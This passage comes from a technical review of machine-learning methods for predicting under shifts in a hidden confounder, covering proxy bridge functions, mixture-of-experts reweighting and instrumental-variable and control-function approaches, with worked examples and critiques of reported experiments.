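| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

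The bridge beat every alternative, though one of them, IRM, had no data from the new domain. The bridge closed 59% of the gap between pooled ERM and the model trained on the new domain in the first task, 77% in the second and 22% in the third. In a separate test of the concept version, AUROC stayed almost constant as P(U = 1) moved from 0.1 to 0.9.

Results on real chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection were mixed. The task was to predict the label "no finding", which means the radiologist's report mentioned no abnormality. The experimenters resampled the images so that the link between this label and the patient's sex changed between domains, and used age as the proxy.

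Adaptation recovered much of the performance of a model trained on the new domain when the concept was a numerical summary of the report. But the label comes from the report, so using reports from the new domain is close to having labels there. The result is therefore weak evidence of the proxy's value.

Without the reports, and with two training domains, the bridge was only marginally better than a model trained on the pooled data, and it did not beat kernel methods that used no data from the new domain. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the domains may have been too few or too similar; P(U = 1) was 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other.

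Age may also have been a poor proxy. U = 1 appears to mean a woman without findings or a man with them, and U = 0 the reverse. Since the sample had equal numbers of men and women, half the patients in each U group had findings. If age is related to findings but not to sex, its distribution is the same in both groups, and adding more domains would not help recover U from it.

### Proxies that give the same reading for different confounder values

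*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) tries to relax the requirements on the proxy. It calls W imperfect if two or more values of U give it exactly the same distribution. For example, an inspector who assesses drones may recognise high-quality manufacturing but give the same mixture of assessments to fair and poor work. Values of U with the same proxy distribution form a latent equivalent class, so the classes in this example are {high} and {fair, poor}.

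The proxy's distribution in each domain is then a mixture with one component per class:

P(w | x, domain r) = Σⱼ πⱼ(x, r) Pⱼ(w)

where πⱼ(x, r) is the share of class j among cases with input x. The rank condition now applies to the matrix of these shares, with one row per training domain and one column per class. In the drone example, two suitable manufacturers are enough to satisfy it, although U has three values.

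Under this condition, the proxy distribution in a new domain is a weighted combination of the training distributions, and the weights can be negative. Several bridge functions may fit the training domains, but they all give the same prediction in the new one. Rahiminasab and colleagues conclude that the correct predictor E[Y | x, new domain] is identified, but this does not follow if Y differs between values of U in the same class.

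Suppose that, for one drone design, the inspector approves 90% of high-quality drones and 20% of the others. Suppose also that 80% of high-quality drones, 60% of fair ones and 20% of poor ones meet a flight-time target.

| Manufacturer | High | Fair | Poor | Approved | Meet target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 55% | 54.0% |
| Training 2 | 20% | 16% | 64% | 34% | 38.4% |
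| New | 20% | 64% | 16% | 34% | 57.6% |

The new manufacturer has the same approval rate as the second training manufacturer, so every bridge that fits the training data predicts 38.4%, but the correct figure is 57.6%. Only the distribution of U has changed, so this is a latent shift.

Rahiminasab and colleagues add a compatibility assumption to exclude such cases. It requires that each class can be assigned a number so that the mean of Y in every training domain equals the average of these numbers, weighted by that domain's class shares. In the drone example, 0.8 for high quality and 0.28 for the other class satisfy it exactly. Such numbers always exist when there are as many training domains as classes and the matrix has full rank, so the assumption then excludes nothing.

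A third training manufacturer could expose the problem if its ratio of fair to poor drones were different. But the assumption covers only training domains, so it could hold in any number of them and still fail in the new one. A valid guarantee needs a stronger assumption, such as that E[Y | x, u] is the same for every u in a class, or that the mixture within each class is the same across all domains, including the new one.

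### Active querying

Proxies such as an expert's assessments can be expensive, so Rahiminasab and colleagues also choose which cases to measure. Their method, PQAL, starts with a bridge fitted to the training domains. It then repeatedly selects the cases for which its estimate of W's features is most uncertain, obtains their proxy values and updates the model. The researchers show that, under further assumptions, this strategy finds domains with new combinations of the classes whenever the pool contains them. PQAL had lower error than random selection in both of their simulated data sets.

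In the experiments, two of every five queries also returned the label Y, and PQAL used labels from the new domain to adjust its bridge. The table gives mean squared error at the largest shift. "Few-shot ERM" trains on the original data plus the queried labels. The last column is for a model with access to all the candidate data from the new domain.

| Data | Few-shot ERM | Method of Tsai and colleagues | PQAL | All new-domain data |
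|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous W | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulated, discrete W | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Rotated images | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| US census survey | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

PQAL had the lowest error of the three adaptation methods in every row. At the smallest shift, another method was slightly better on three of the five data sets. The infant-health and census data have real features, but the experimenters simulated U, W and Y.

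The identification theorem does not explain these results. In the first simulation, Y = (2U − 1)X and W = sin(8πU) plus noise. The values U = 0.05, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80 all give the same proxy distribution, but the slopes of Y on X are −0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. There are infinitely many such classes of U values and only two training domains, so the rank condition fails as well.

This proxy did little to help the method of Tsai and colleagues, which received no labels from the new domain. Its error was 1.093, whereas using the average training slope without any adaptation would give about 1.02, and predicting 0 for every case would give 0.54. PQAL's error was lower than 0.54, but probably because of the labels it received. It also did better than few-shot ERM, which received labels too, and this suggests that PQAL used them better. The experiments did not include PQAL without labels, so they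 do not show whether the proxy queries alone would have worked.

### Transferring a causal effect

Sometimes the aim is to predict the result of an intervention in a new domain. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues prove that this can require even less data from that domain: only W. Their formula is

P_new(y | do(x)) = P(y | E, x) P(W | E, x)† P_new(W)

Here E indexes the training domains, P(y | E, x) is a row of outcome probabilities with one entry per domain, and † marks a pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse for a matrix that may not be square. The product of the first two factors is a bridge function for the event Y = y.

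The causal effect is the bridge averaged over P(W), rather than over P(W | x) as in ordinary prediction. In the stork example, 27% of the new regions are rural, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.886 × 0.27 + 0.029 × 0.73 = 0.26. This is correct, and the calculation uses no stork counts or birth rates from the new domain.

| Method | Training data | Data from the new domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | X, W, C, Y from one domain | X | Prediction |
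| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | X, W, C, Y from one domain | X, W, C | Prediction |
| Tsai and colleagues, without a concept | X, W, Y from several domains | X, W | Prediction |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues | X, W, Y from several domains | X, W and some Y | Prediction |
| Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues | X, W, Y from several domains | W | Causal effect |

The proof requires the rank of P(W | E, x) to be at least the number of values of U. This combines the two earlier rank conditions, since both the proxy and the domains must be informative enough. In simulations with two training domains and 20,000 observations, errors grew as the columns of this matrix came closer to being linearly dependent. An analyst can check how close they are without observing U. Probabilities calculated directly from the formula were off by 0.058 on average, and those obtained by fitting the whole causal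 model by maximum likelihood were off by 0.040.

They also applied the formula to hotel searches on Expedia, to estimate how often users would click on a hotel if it appeared at the top of the list. Each hotel was a domain, with 25 for training and 18 as targets. The price band was the proxy. Expedia had ranked the hotels at random in some searches, which allowed an independent estimate of the true effect.

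The formula's average error was 0.044, a small improvement on the 0.051 from using the click rate of top-ranked hotels in the pooled training data. All 18 of the formula's confidence intervals overlapped with those from the random rankings, but so did those from an unadjusted estimate. The method assumes that a hotel's position is independent of its price given U, which is false if Expedia's ranking algorithm uses price directly. One of the suggested confounders, distance from the city centre, is also fixed for each hotel, so it cannot confound position and clicks within a domain.

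## One proxy and a mixture of experts

The proxy methods described so far need either a concept variable or labelled data from several domains, and most also need proxy values from the new domain. Prashant and colleagues train without data from the new domain and with only one variable besides X and Y. This variable can be a discrete proxy W or a record of which of several datasets each case came from. In the second version, only one dataset needs labels, so several health centres could supply patient records even if only one recorded the diagnosis.

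A larger version of the stork example, with three yes-or-no features for each region, shows how the method works. Given U, the features are independent, and each is "yes" with probability 0.8 when U = 1 and 0.2 when U = 0. The label, the census proxy and the fall in P(U = 1) from 0.5 to 0.1 are as before. In training, a region with three "yes" features has U = 1 with probability 0.985, and a region with two has U = 1 with probability 0.8.

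### Training in two stages

The first stage learns to predict the proxy from the input. If W is independent of X given U, then

P(W | x) = Σᵤ P(W | u) P(u | x)

A neural network, the encoder, turns x into the probabilities P(u | x). The decoder is a table of probabilities P(W | u). To choose the number of values of U, Prashant and colleagues start with one and add more until the error on held-out data stops falling. On census data from three states, this gave the correct number, three. In the version with several datasets, the dataset label replaces W.

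Many pairs of encoder and decoder fit equally well, so the training loss includes a penalty on the decoder. With k proxy values, the penalty is the largest value, over all u, of

(1/k) Σ_w (P(w | u) − 1/k)²

This is the variance of one row of the table. Suppose that for each value of U, some input reveals it with certainty. The proxy distribution at that input is then a row of the true table. This row must also be an average of the rows of any rival table, and an average of rows cannot have a higher variance than the most variable of them. The true table therefore never has a larger penalty than a rival.

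Wrong values of P(W = 1 | u) can have the same penalty as the true ones. If the true values are 0.9 and 0.2, changing 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the penalty unchanged, because it depends only on the more extreme row. The encoder can still fit the data, but it gives U = 1 a probability of 0.125 for inputs where U is certainly 0.

The second stage trains a mixture of experts, a set of predictors whose outputs the model averages with weights that depend on the input. Each value of U has its own expert, which learns P(Y | x, u), and the encoder supplies the weights P(u | x). The experts share every layer except the last, and this sharing reduces overfitting when some values of U are rare.

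This second stage does not guarantee that the predictor is identified, although Prashant and colleagues conclude that identifying P(u | x) is enough. For a region with two "yes" features, the training data require only that 0.8 times the first expert's output plus 0.2 times the second's equals 0.68. The correct outputs, 0.8 and 0.2, satisfy this, but so do 0.68 and 0.68, and reweighting the experts later has no effect if their outputs are equal. Each input that reveals U determines one expert's output, and the shared layers may extend what the experts learn from these inputs to ambiguous ones. Using W as well as X to weight the experts during training would supply the missing equations, much as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover P(Y | x, u) from P(Y | x, W). This is not possible when only one dataset has labels and there is no proxy.

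### Reweighting for the new domain

In the new domain, the experts stay the same and their weights change:

P_new(u | x) = P(u | x) r(u) / Σᵥ P(v | x) r(v), where r(u) = P_new(u) / P(u)

To estimate the ratios r(u), the method uses black box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed for changes in label frequencies. Here U takes the place of the label. The estimate is

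r = C⁻¹μ

where Cᵢⱼ is how often, in training, a classifier predicts value i when the true value is j, and μᵢ is how often it predicts i in the new domain. Because U is never recorded, the encoder's probabilities have to stand in for the true values in C.

In the example, a classifier could predict U = 1 whenever at least two features are "yes". It would be right 89.6% of the time, whether U is 0 or 1. If it predicts U = 1 for 18.3% of the new regions, P(U = 1) must be (0.183 − 0.104) / 0.792 = 0.1. Reweighting with this value gives the correct prediction for a region with two "yes" features, 0.385, just as if U had been recorded.

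Training needs nothing from the new domain, but prediction needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from it, because one region is not enough to estimate P(U = 1). The standard error of the estimate would be about 0.05 with 100 regions and about 0.005 with 10,000. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes more accurate as the batch and the training set grow, and less accurate as C gets closer to singular. A hospital that wanted a prediction for its first patient would have to use the training frequencies instead.

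### The weak-overlap condition

The theory assumes that U is discrete, that W is independent of X and Y given U, that P(W | U) satisfies the usual rank condition, and that every value of U in the new domain also occurs in the labelled training data. It allows either X to cause Y or Y to cause X, whereas the multi-domain method of Tsai and colleagues assumes that X causes Y.

The unusual assumption is weak overlap. For every value u, there must be some input x with

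P(u | x) ≥ η, where η is greater than ½

Take any two models that fit the distribution of X and W and satisfy these assumptions. Prashant and colleagues prove that, after relabelling, their values of P(u | x) differ by at most a constant times

(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This ratio is 2 at η = 0.6, 0.125 at η = 0.9 and about 0.01 at η = 0.99. If U has two values, the proof gives a constant of 1. The bound is then useless at η = 0.6, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, but at η = 0.99 it nearly determines P(u | x). The constant grows with the number of values U can take.

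The method fails on the original stork example, which has one feature and η = 0.8. A model can treat every region with many storks as U = 1 and every other region as U = 0. This fits the proxy data exactly if P(W = 1 | u) is 0.76 and 0.34 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, and the penalty is lower than for the true model because the rows are flatter. Reweighting cannot change a probability of 0 or 1, so the prediction for X = 1 stays at 0.68 in the new domain. With three features, η is 0.985, and the same kind of mistake only changes a probability from 0.80 to 0.81.

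The condition is hardest to meet for values of U that are rare in training, yet the method is meant for cases where such values become common later. If U = 1 in only 5% of the training cases, an input has to be 171 times as likely under U = 1 as under U = 0 for the probability of U = 1 to reach 90%. An input with three "yes" features is 64 times as likely, which gives a probability of 77%.

### Do more features help?

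Prashant and colleagues consider it infeasible to check weak overlap directly on large datasets, so they argue instead that it should hold when X has many features. They adapt a result from *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) about medical and social studies that compare treated and untreated people. If the recorded features never make anyone's treatment nearly certain, the average amount of new information per feature must shrink towards zero as features are added. So if every feature adds at least a fixed amount of information about U, some inputs must eventually make the value of U almost certain. In the example, ten "yes" features would give odds of more than a million to one.

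The argument fails if the extra features are redundant, if only a few features depend on U, or if X carries information about U only through a limited summary. For example, a street photograph might reveal the neighbourhood exactly but give no other information about income. If no neighbourhood is more than 80% low-income, extra pixels cannot make a low income more than 80% certain.

The proof covers only a confounder with two values, and the conclusion does not extend to three. Suppose that photographs come equally often from three regions, and that their pixels reveal the landscape exactly. Region 1 is half forest and half lakes, region 2 half forest and half desert, and region 3 half lakes and half snow. More pixels help distinguish each pair of regions on average, as the argument requires. But a photograph of a forest is equally likely to come from region 1 or 2, and one of a lake from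 region 1 or 3, so the probability of region 1 never exceeds 50%.

The method is unnecessary if nearly every input reveals U. Reweighting is most useful when a few inputs are conclusive and many are not. With three features, 48% of the training regions contain both "yes" and "no".

### Simulated tests

Prashant and colleagues first used simulated data in which U has three values. In the test with a proxy, the probabilities of these values changed from 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5 in training to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the new domain. The main relationship between the features and the label has one sign for the first value of U and the opposite sign for the other two, so a rule learned from the training majority is wrong for most of the new cases. The table gives accuracy in the new domain, in per cent.

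| Method | One proxy | Several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| IRM | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| V-REx | 52.3 | 49.0 |
| Bridge method of Tsai and colleagues | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| Mixture of experts, no penalty | 87.0 | 79.4 |
| Mixture of experts | 89.6 | 81.1 |

The mixture of experts performed far better than everything else. The variance penalty added only 2.6 points with a proxy and 1.7 with several datasets, and the second gain is less than half the standard deviation across runs. There was no such comparison on real data.

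IRM and V-REx were given the true values of U during training, but each learns a single predictor meant to work in every domain. The bridge method needs both a proxy and several domains. The experimenters replaced whichever was missing with random noise, so its scores are weak evidence of how it performs when its assumptions hold.

The test with several datasets is hard to interpret. Only one of the three training datasets contains every value of U, so the theory requires that one to be labelled. Its mix of U values (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1) is close to the new domain's, so ERM trained on it alone should have scored well above 46.6%. The ERM baseline therefore probably used other training data.

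### Tests on census data

The real data came from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. In the first three tasks below, the share of the minority value of U rose from 5% to 95%. In the last two, people from Puerto Rico made up at most 20% of each training dataset and 90% of the new domain. The experimenters chose to combine California with Puerto Rico and South Dakota because models transferred worst between California and those two places.

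| Task | Hidden confounder | Extra variable | ERM | Best other baseline | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Public insurance, independent living | 67.0 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| Public health cover | Age | Simulated proxy, 80% accurate | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| Long commute | State | Simulated proxy, 95% accurate | 55.2 | 56.2 | 65.8 |
| Income | State | Three datasets | 80.5 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
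| Same address as last year | State | Three datasets | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

The mixture of experts had the highest accuracy on all five tasks, but its lead ranged from almost 10 points for commuting to 0.3 for addresses, where the standard deviation was 0.8. The lead was 0.7 points for employment, the only task with a natural proxy. For public health cover, accuracy was 3.3 points higher than with ERM, but AUROC rose only from 0.736 to 0.742. The adjustment may mainly have corrected how often the model predicted positives, without ranking people much better.

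The bridge method used so much memory that it was trained on only 5,000 cases per task, although the employment data had 170,000. The mixture of experts has an advantage here because its training time grows linearly with the number of cases, while the bridge method's grows with the cube of that number. No baseline combined observed values of U with reweighted predictions, so the tests do not show how much accuracy was lost by having to infer U.

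Rahiminasab and colleagues later tested the method on their simulated data with a discrete proxy, where it did worse than few-shot ERM at every size of shift. At the largest shift, its mean squared error was 0.473, compared with 0.279 for few-shot ERM. But X was independent of U in that simulation, so the inputs carried no information about U or the change in P(U). The outcome was Y = U³X, and predicting 0 for every case would give an error of 0.477. The method's error was within 2% of this baseline at all five sizes of shift, so it seems to have learned almost nothing, even about the training domain.

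### A predictor that is meant to change

Unlike IRM and other invariant methods, the mixture of experts keeps only P(Y | x, u) fixed and lets P(Y | x) change with the frequency of U.

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) compares the two aims directly, using training data that include labels for the misleading factor. This factor is colour for handwritten digits and the patient's sex for chest X-rays. In the paper's graph, a hidden confounder affects both the factor and the label. The proposed method uses unlabelled images from the new domain to reweight the combinations of label and factor. The paper tests it in 21 domains, in which the correlation between label and factor ranges from one extreme to the other.

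ERM performed steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while classifiers designed to be invariant performed about equally well at every correlation. The reweighted classifier matched the best invariant one when label and factor were unrelated, and outperformed it when they were correlated in either direction. For the digits, batches of 64 images were enough to show this pattern, and batches of 512 came closer to the result obtained with the true frequencies.

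Both reweighting methods assume that the distribution of inputs for a given value of the hidden or misleading factor stays the same across domains. Suppose a new census form made people answer "yes" more often, with no change in U. The mixture of experts would then overestimate P(U = 1) and raise its predictions for every ambiguous region.

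## Using an outside source of variation: instruments and control functions

Proxy methods and the mixture of experts estimate how common each value of U has become. Economists have long used a different approach, which leaves U hidden and relies on a variable that affects X from outside the system. If that variable is unrelated to U, the changes in Y that follow it show the effect of X.

An instrument is a recorded variable A that moves X, is independent of U, and affects Y only through X. For blood pressure and heart damage, A could be a randomly assigned dose of a drug, provided that the drug affects the heart only by changing blood pressure. Let A (the dose relative to the average), U, E and N be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

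X = A + U + E

Y = X + U + N

Least squares gives a slope of Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 4/3, although the causal slope is 1. The instrumental-variables estimate is

Cov(A, Y) / Cov(A, X) = 1/1 = 1

Raising the dose by one unit raises both blood pressure and heart damage by one unit on average. Age does not distort the comparison, because average age is the same at every dose. Two-stage least squares gives the same answer by predicting blood pressure X from dose A, then regressing heart damage Y on the prediction.

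We cannot detect a violation of the third condition from the data in this example, and even a small violation can cause a large error if the instrument is weak. Suppose each unit of the drug also adds 0.1 to heart damage directly. The estimate becomes 1.1. If the drug raised blood pressure by only 0.1 per unit, the same direct effect would make the estimate 2.

A control function uses the same information differently. The residual V = X − A = U + E is the part of blood pressure that the dose does not explain. Among patients with the same V, blood pressure differs only because of the dose, which is independent of age. Adding V to the regression gives

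E[Y | X, V] = X + V/2

The coefficient of X is again 1. The term V/2 is the average of U given V, so controlling for V removes the confounding even though we still don't know anyone's age.

This form is convenient for nonlinear effects. If Y = f(X) + U + N, then E[Y | X, V] = f(X) + ψ(V), where ψ(V) is the average of U given V. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) points out that flexible regression methods can estimate this conditional expectation directly. The nonlinear two-stage approach instead has to solve E[Y | A] = E[f(X) | A] for the unknown function f.

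### Actions that move latent features

Now suppose that a clinic has photographs of patients' retinas instead of blood-pressure readings. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study inputs of this kind with the model

S := MA + V

X := g(S)

Y := ℓ(S) + R

S contains the latent features that generate the photograph and affect the outcome. The action A, here the dose, affects S linearly through a matrix M. The noise terms V and R are independent of A but may depend on each other, because a hidden confounder such as age can affect both. The aim is to predict the average outcome for doses outside the training range, which is called intervention extrapolation.

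Regressing Y on the dose is not enough, even though the dose is random. Saengkyongam and colleagues construct two models in which the average outcome is 1/6 for every action between 0 and 1. For actions between −3 and −2, the average computed from their densities is 1/6 in one model and 1/12 in the other. The printed proof miscalculates the first of these two averages, but the models still differ.

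The latent features supply the missing information. Suppose S is recorded, with S = A + V, V = U + E and Y = S² + U + N. Training doses run from −1 to 1, and all the noise is normal. A dose of 3 would move the average patient to S = 3, and some training patients already have that value, for instance those with a dose of 1 and V = 2. But these patients tend to be old, so a regression of Y on S alone would overstate the effect at S = 3 by between 1 and 2. Adding V to the regression separates S² from V/2. Averaging (3 + V)² over the patients then gives 11, the correct average outcome for a dose of 3.

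Extrapolating in the dose therefore relies on interpolating in S. The theory requires V to have unlimited range, so that every value of S can occur at every dose. In practice, the training data may include few patients with the relevant values of S. At a dose of 3, half of all patients would have S above 3, compared with about 2.5% in training.

### Why a linear constraint identifies the features

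When S is latent, an encoder φ has to find it in the photographs. The average of S at each dose is a straight-line function of the dose, so Saengkyongam and colleagues require the same of the average of φ(X). They also require φ to be invertible, because an encoder that always returned 0 would satisfy the first condition. They prove that the encoder must then give

φ(X) = HS + c

for some invertible matrix H and constant vector c, which is an affine map of the true features.

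The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Write h(s) = φ(g(s)) for the encoder's output when the true feature is s. The constraint says that, for every training dose a,

E[ h(Ma + V) ] = wa + α

Differentiating with respect to a gives

E[ h′(Ma + V) ] = w/M

So the average slope of h around the point Ma is the same at every training dose. The slope itself could still vary, because steep and shallow stretches might cancel in the average. Two conditions on V rule out this cancellation. Its density must be analytic (equal to a power series around each point), which extends the equation from the training doses to all doses. Its characteristic function must have no zeros, so that averaging over V cannot completely remove any wave in h′. The slope of h is then constant, so h is a straight line.

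For example, suppose the distorted encoder is h(s) = s + ½ sin s. If V is normal with variance 2, the average output at dose a is a + 0.18 sin a, which is not linear in a, so the encoder violates the constraint. If V were uniform between −π and π, the sine term would average to zero at every dose and the wrong encoder would satisfy the constraint. Averaging over the normal V never removes a sine term entirely, but it shrinks sin 3s by a factor of about 8,000, so a real sample would be unlikely to reveal that distortion.

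This method does not need disentanglement, because the dose still moves the features linearly even if the matrix H mixes them. The dose would not move a nonlinearly stretched feature linearly, so identifiability up to stretching, common in other theorems, is not enough here.

The requirements on the actions are strict. There must be at least as many actions as features, and together they must be able to move the features in every direction. If the photographs also showed a patient's age, age would be one of the features and some action would have to change it. The image also cannot contain noise, though *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) describes a related method that allows it.

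### Predicting the effect of untried actions

The full method, Rep4Ex-CF, has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct X, with a penalty when the average of φ(X) departs from a straight-line function of A.
2. Regress φ(X) on A and keep the residuals V̂.
3. Fit Y with a sum of two functions, ν(φ(X)) + ψ(V̂).
4. For a new action a*, add each training residual to the features predicted for a*, apply ν and average the results. Then correct the constant so that the model reproduces the training mean of Y.

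If a photograph of a patient on the new dose is also available, the prediction for that patient is ν(φ(x)) + ψ(φ(x) − features predicted for a*). This is a form of domain generalisation in which the new domain differs by a known action.

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. With 10-dimensional inputs and two or four latent features, the encoder recovered the features almost perfectly up to an affine map when the actions had a strong effect. An ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder did much worse.

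In a test with one feature, the outcome followed the curve −2s + 10 sin s. The method extrapolated better as the training range widened from ±0.2 to ±0.7 and ±1.2, and was nearly perfect at ±1.2. It also worked with moderate noise in X and at all four levels of confounding, with correlations between V and R from 0 to 0.9. In tests with two, four and ten features, training actions lay between −1 and 1 and test actions between −3 and −1. The method's error was far below that of a neural network trained to predict Y from A, and close to that of a version given the true features.

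The neural network did not receive X as input, however. No comparison used the learned features without the control function, so the tests do not show how much of the gain came from correcting for U. Actions also followed the linear model in every simulation. As a check on real data, Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest holding out a range of actions and comparing the error there with the error on a random test set.

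Gene experiments give some idea of how well a similar assumption works on real data. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) assumes that switching off a gene shifts the mean of some latent features. Under this assumption, data on two single-gene knockouts determine the effect of knocking out both genes, but not the effect of knocking out a third. On real cells, the method beat earlier deep-learning models but only matched a linear version of itself. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) notes that guarantees of this type each hold under specific structural conditions.

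### Images from another domain as instruments

Photograph collections rarely record a random action that could serve as an instrument. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) describes instruments as hard to find in computer vision and language processing, and uses artificial changes instead, such as rotating a picture of a cat by a random angle. The angle changes the image X and is independent of the hidden confounder U, but it has no effect on the label Y, so it cannot identify how other features affect Y. It can only discourage the model from using features that the rotation changes.

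Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders*, propose that inputs from one domain can serve as instruments for another. In their graph, a factor F that is common to all domains, such as an animal's size and limbs, affects the image in each one. Each domain also has its own hidden confounder, such as lighting or background, which affects both image and label. With unit variances, a linear version for two domains is

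X₁ = F + U₁ + E₁

Y₁ = X₁ + U₁ + N₁

X₂ = F + U₂ + E₂

X₂ is an instrument for X₁ because it is related to X₁ through F, is independent of U₁, and is related to Y₁ only through X₁. The ratio Cov(X₂, Y₁) / Cov(X₂, X₁) therefore equals the causal slope, which is 1. Yuan and colleagues prove that the two-stage estimate converges to the causal coefficients in the linear case.

Their method for images, IV-DG, first trains a feature extractor and classifier by ERM on the pooled domains. It then picks one domain as domain 1 and alternates between two stages:

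1. For every other domain, train a separate extractor to make the features of each class match those of the same class in domain 1.
2. Train the classifier to predict domain 1's labels from the matched features of the other domains.

### Do these instruments meet the definition?

The linear calculation needs pairs. Each X₂ must come with an X₁ that has the same F, as if someone had photographed the same animal in both domains. The answer depends on how such pairs arise:

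| How X₂ is paired with X₁ | Slope estimate |
|---|---|
| Same F, independent confounders | 1 |
| Same F, confounders with correlation 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Same F and same confounder | 1.5 |
| At random | No estimate (0/0) |
| By equal label | 1.75 |
| Least squares in domain 1, no instrument | 1.33 |

Shared latent causes break the independence condition. If two hospitals examine the same patients, age, the confounder, is the same in both, so an instrument from the second hospital is correlated with it and gives a worse estimate than least squares. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that lambs usually appear on grass. If the animal and its background are related in every domain, the backgrounds are also related across domains.

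The image collections contain no pairs, so IV-DG matches images by label. Because Y₁ depends on U₁, an X₂ chosen to match Y₁ also depends on U₁. In the linear example, matching by label gives a slope of Var(Y₁) / Cov(X₁, Y₁) = 7/4, which is further from the truth than any other estimate in the table. Yuan and colleagues argue that images of the same class share F, and that neural networks can still learn a stable relationship from them.

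Because the second stage uses only pairs with equal labels, predicting domain 1's label from a domain 2 image is the same as predicting that image's own label. IV-DG is therefore ordinary supervised training on features that the first stage has aligned by class. The alignment can help without any instrument. If one domain has dark cats and another has bright cats, aligning them tends to make the features depend less on brightness.

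The graph may also be wrong for photographs, because it makes the image a cause of the label, whereas in LaCIM the animal determines the label directly. An arrow from F to Y₁ would violate the condition that the instrument affects the label only through X₁.

### Results for IV-DG

In linear simulations, where the shared factor was the same in all domains, the instrumental estimate from two domains was better than averages of least-squares slopes from up to eight domains. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on two image benchmarks.

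| Method | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.9 | 60.5 |
| IRM | 82.9 | – |
| Best other method | 83.1 | 63.1 |
| IV-DG without the two stages | 81.6 | 61.9 |
| IV-DG | 84.4 | 64.2 |

The two stages added 2.8 points on PACS and 2.3 on Office-Home, so the alignment seems useful. The comparison with other methods is less reliable, because Yuan and colleagues took the competitors' figures from earlier papers and used validation images from the test domain to choose domain 1 and the weights of the other domains. The weights changed the PACS average by at most 0.7 points, but the choice of domain 1 changed accuracy on art images by 2.3 points.

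### What happens when U shifts

Methods based on a valid instrument have an advantage over the proxy methods. They put no limit on the number of values U can take and need no measurement of it. The cost appears when the distribution of U changes. For the blood-pressure example with an instrument, the mean squared errors are:

| Domain | Least squares, slope 4/3 | Causal, slope 1 | Control function, dose known |
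|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.67 | 2 | 1.5 |
| New, Var(A) = 9 | 2.56 | 2 | 1.5 |
| New, Var(U) = 9 | 5.22 | 10 | 3.5 |

The control function, X + V/2, is the best predictor in the first two rows because it uses the information about U contained in V. In the third row, the correct coefficient of V rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and using it would reduce the error to 1.9. Unlabelled data from the new domain would show that the variance of V had risen from 2 to 10. But a rise in Var(E) to 9 would look the same in those data, and the correct coefficient would then be 0.1. The instrument cannot distinguish the two cases, but a proxy for U could.

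Extrapolation to new actions has the same weakness, because it averages over the training residuals. In the example with Y = S² + U + N, the predicted outcome for a dose of 3 is 11. If the mean of U were one unit higher in a new hospital, the correct figure would be 19.

Gnecco and colleagues make this limitation explicit. Their guarantee holds the joint distribution of the hidden noise terms fixed and lets only A shift. Within that limit, they improve on the causal predictor without needing A in the new domain. Suppose that

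X₁ = A + V₁, X₂ = A + V₂, Y = X₁ + V₁ + N

with V₁, V₂ and N independent and of variance 1. One instrument cannot identify the separate effects of two features. However, the difference X₁ − X₂ = V₁ − V₂ does not contain A, so a predictor can use it safely. Their boosted control function is X₁ + (X₁ − X₂)/2, with an error of 1.5 compared with 2 for the causal predictor, however A changes. They report that it also outperformed standard methods on California house prices under new shifts, with location as A.

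A more recent method uses a change in how U affects Y. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the linear effect of X on Y is the same in every domain. Subtracting one domain's average of Y given X from another's cancels this effect and leaves a contrast that reflects the confounding. The method then regresses Y on X, adjusting for the contrast and the domain. This works if the contrast determines the confounding bias and enough variation in X remains after the adjustment. The second condition fails for the blood-pressure model because the average of U given X is proportional to X, so the contrast determines X exactly.

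In six simulations, including one where the distribution of U also shifted, the method had the lowest average error in estimating the causal coefficients once there were more than 2,000 observations. A further test used viewing times from two domains of a video platform, one where the usual algorithm chose the videos and one where the choice was random. Measured against coefficients from separate random data, the method's error was 0.019, compared with 0.129 for least squares and 0.171 for anchor regression. The methods did not use information about which domain was random. An analyst who had that information could have run least squares on the random domain alone.

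## Spurious correlations in fine-tuned language models and reward models

Developers of language models rarely have randomised data like those from the video platform, because users choose their own questions and developers choose which examples to collect.

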